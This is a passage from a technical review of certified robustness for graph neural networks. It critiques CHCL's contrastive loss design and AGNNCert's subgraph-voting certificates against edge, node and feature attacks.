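$$\mathcal L=\lambda_{\text{geo}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{geo}}+\lambda_{\text{CH}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{CH}}.$$

The loss term $\mathcal L_{\text{geo}}$ compares the encoder's outputs for two views of a graph, and $\mathcal L_{\text{CH}}$ compares the signatures of the two views after a small neural network has processed them. No term compares the encoder's output with the signature, although Zhao, Li and Qu describe the method as aligning the two. A fixed calculation produces the signature from the graph, so $\mathcal L_{\text{CH}}$ can train only the small network. The encoder learns from $\mathcal L_{\text{geo}}$ alone, as in any method that drops edges and masks features.

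Accuracy nonetheless dropped clearly when $\lambda_{\text{CH}}$ was 0. If the losses are as printed, the most likely reason is that the final representation contains the processed signature as well as the encoder's output. Any guarantee would then cover only the processed signature, and only if the small network's steepness were limited, and CHCL does not limit it.

Zhao, Li and Qu tested CHCL's robustness by randomly dropping edges or masking features, at rates from 5% to 50%, but did not test it against adversarial attacks. They report that CHCL remained competitive throughout and was more stable than three other contrastive methods when edges were dropped.

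### Certificates for classifiers trained with labels

The most ambitious certificates come from supervised learning. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) covers changes to edges, nodes and features together. It uses no random sampling, so its guarantee holds with certainty, not just with 99.9% confidence.

AGNNCert splits the edges among $T$ subgraphs with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each edge a number. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features, but each edge appears in only one. A graph neural network classifies the node in each subgraph, and the majority vote becomes the prediction. An attacker who adds or deletes one edge changes one subgraph and therefore at most one vote. Each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by 2, so if the winner leads 24 votes to 6, the prediction stays the same after any nine edge changes. A second version makes the edges directed and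 assigns all of a node's outgoing edges to the same subgraph, so an injected node affects only one vote however many edges it has.

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% for node classification against 200 changes. With a GCN, ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, from 73% to 70% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 81% on Pubmed. These results look far better than those for RES, but most of the robustness comes from ignoring the graph.

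To survive 200 edge changes, a prediction needs a lead of at least 400 votes and therefore at least 400 subgraphs. A node in Cora-ML has between five and six links on average. With 400 subgraphs, a node with six links has links in at most six of them and is isolated in the other 394 or more. The network can use only the node's own features in those subgraphs, so it predicts the same class in each. With $T$ subgraphs, a node with fewer than $T/2$ links always gets the class that the network would assign to it with no links. For 400 subgraphs, this applies to every node with fewer than 200 links, which includes the average product in the Amazon graph that Li and Wang tested (71.5 links). An equally accurate classifier that used only the features would have a certificate against any number of edge changes, without a vote.

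The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the features of the node being classified. Li and Wang prove that changing a node's features has a limited effect on other nodes. But an attacker who changes the classified node's own features changes them in all $T$ subgraphs, which can flip every vote. Their motivating example, a fake user who edits their profile to avoid detection, is an attack of this kind.

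The method does not require labels to train the encoder. The same vote could use a frozen contrastive encoder and a linear classifier without changing the proof, though Li and Wang tested only networks trained with labels. For large graphs, the main obstacle would be the amount of computation, which grows with the number of subgraphs. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, classification with 80 subgraphs took 107 seconds instead of 1.1.

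The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) concludes that certified methods still cover only restricted attacks and modest budgets. All the certificates above assume the attack comes after training. Li and Wang warn that a poisoned network may have smaller leads and hence weaker certificates. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) presents the first useful guarantees for node classification when an attacker has changed the training labels or the edges.
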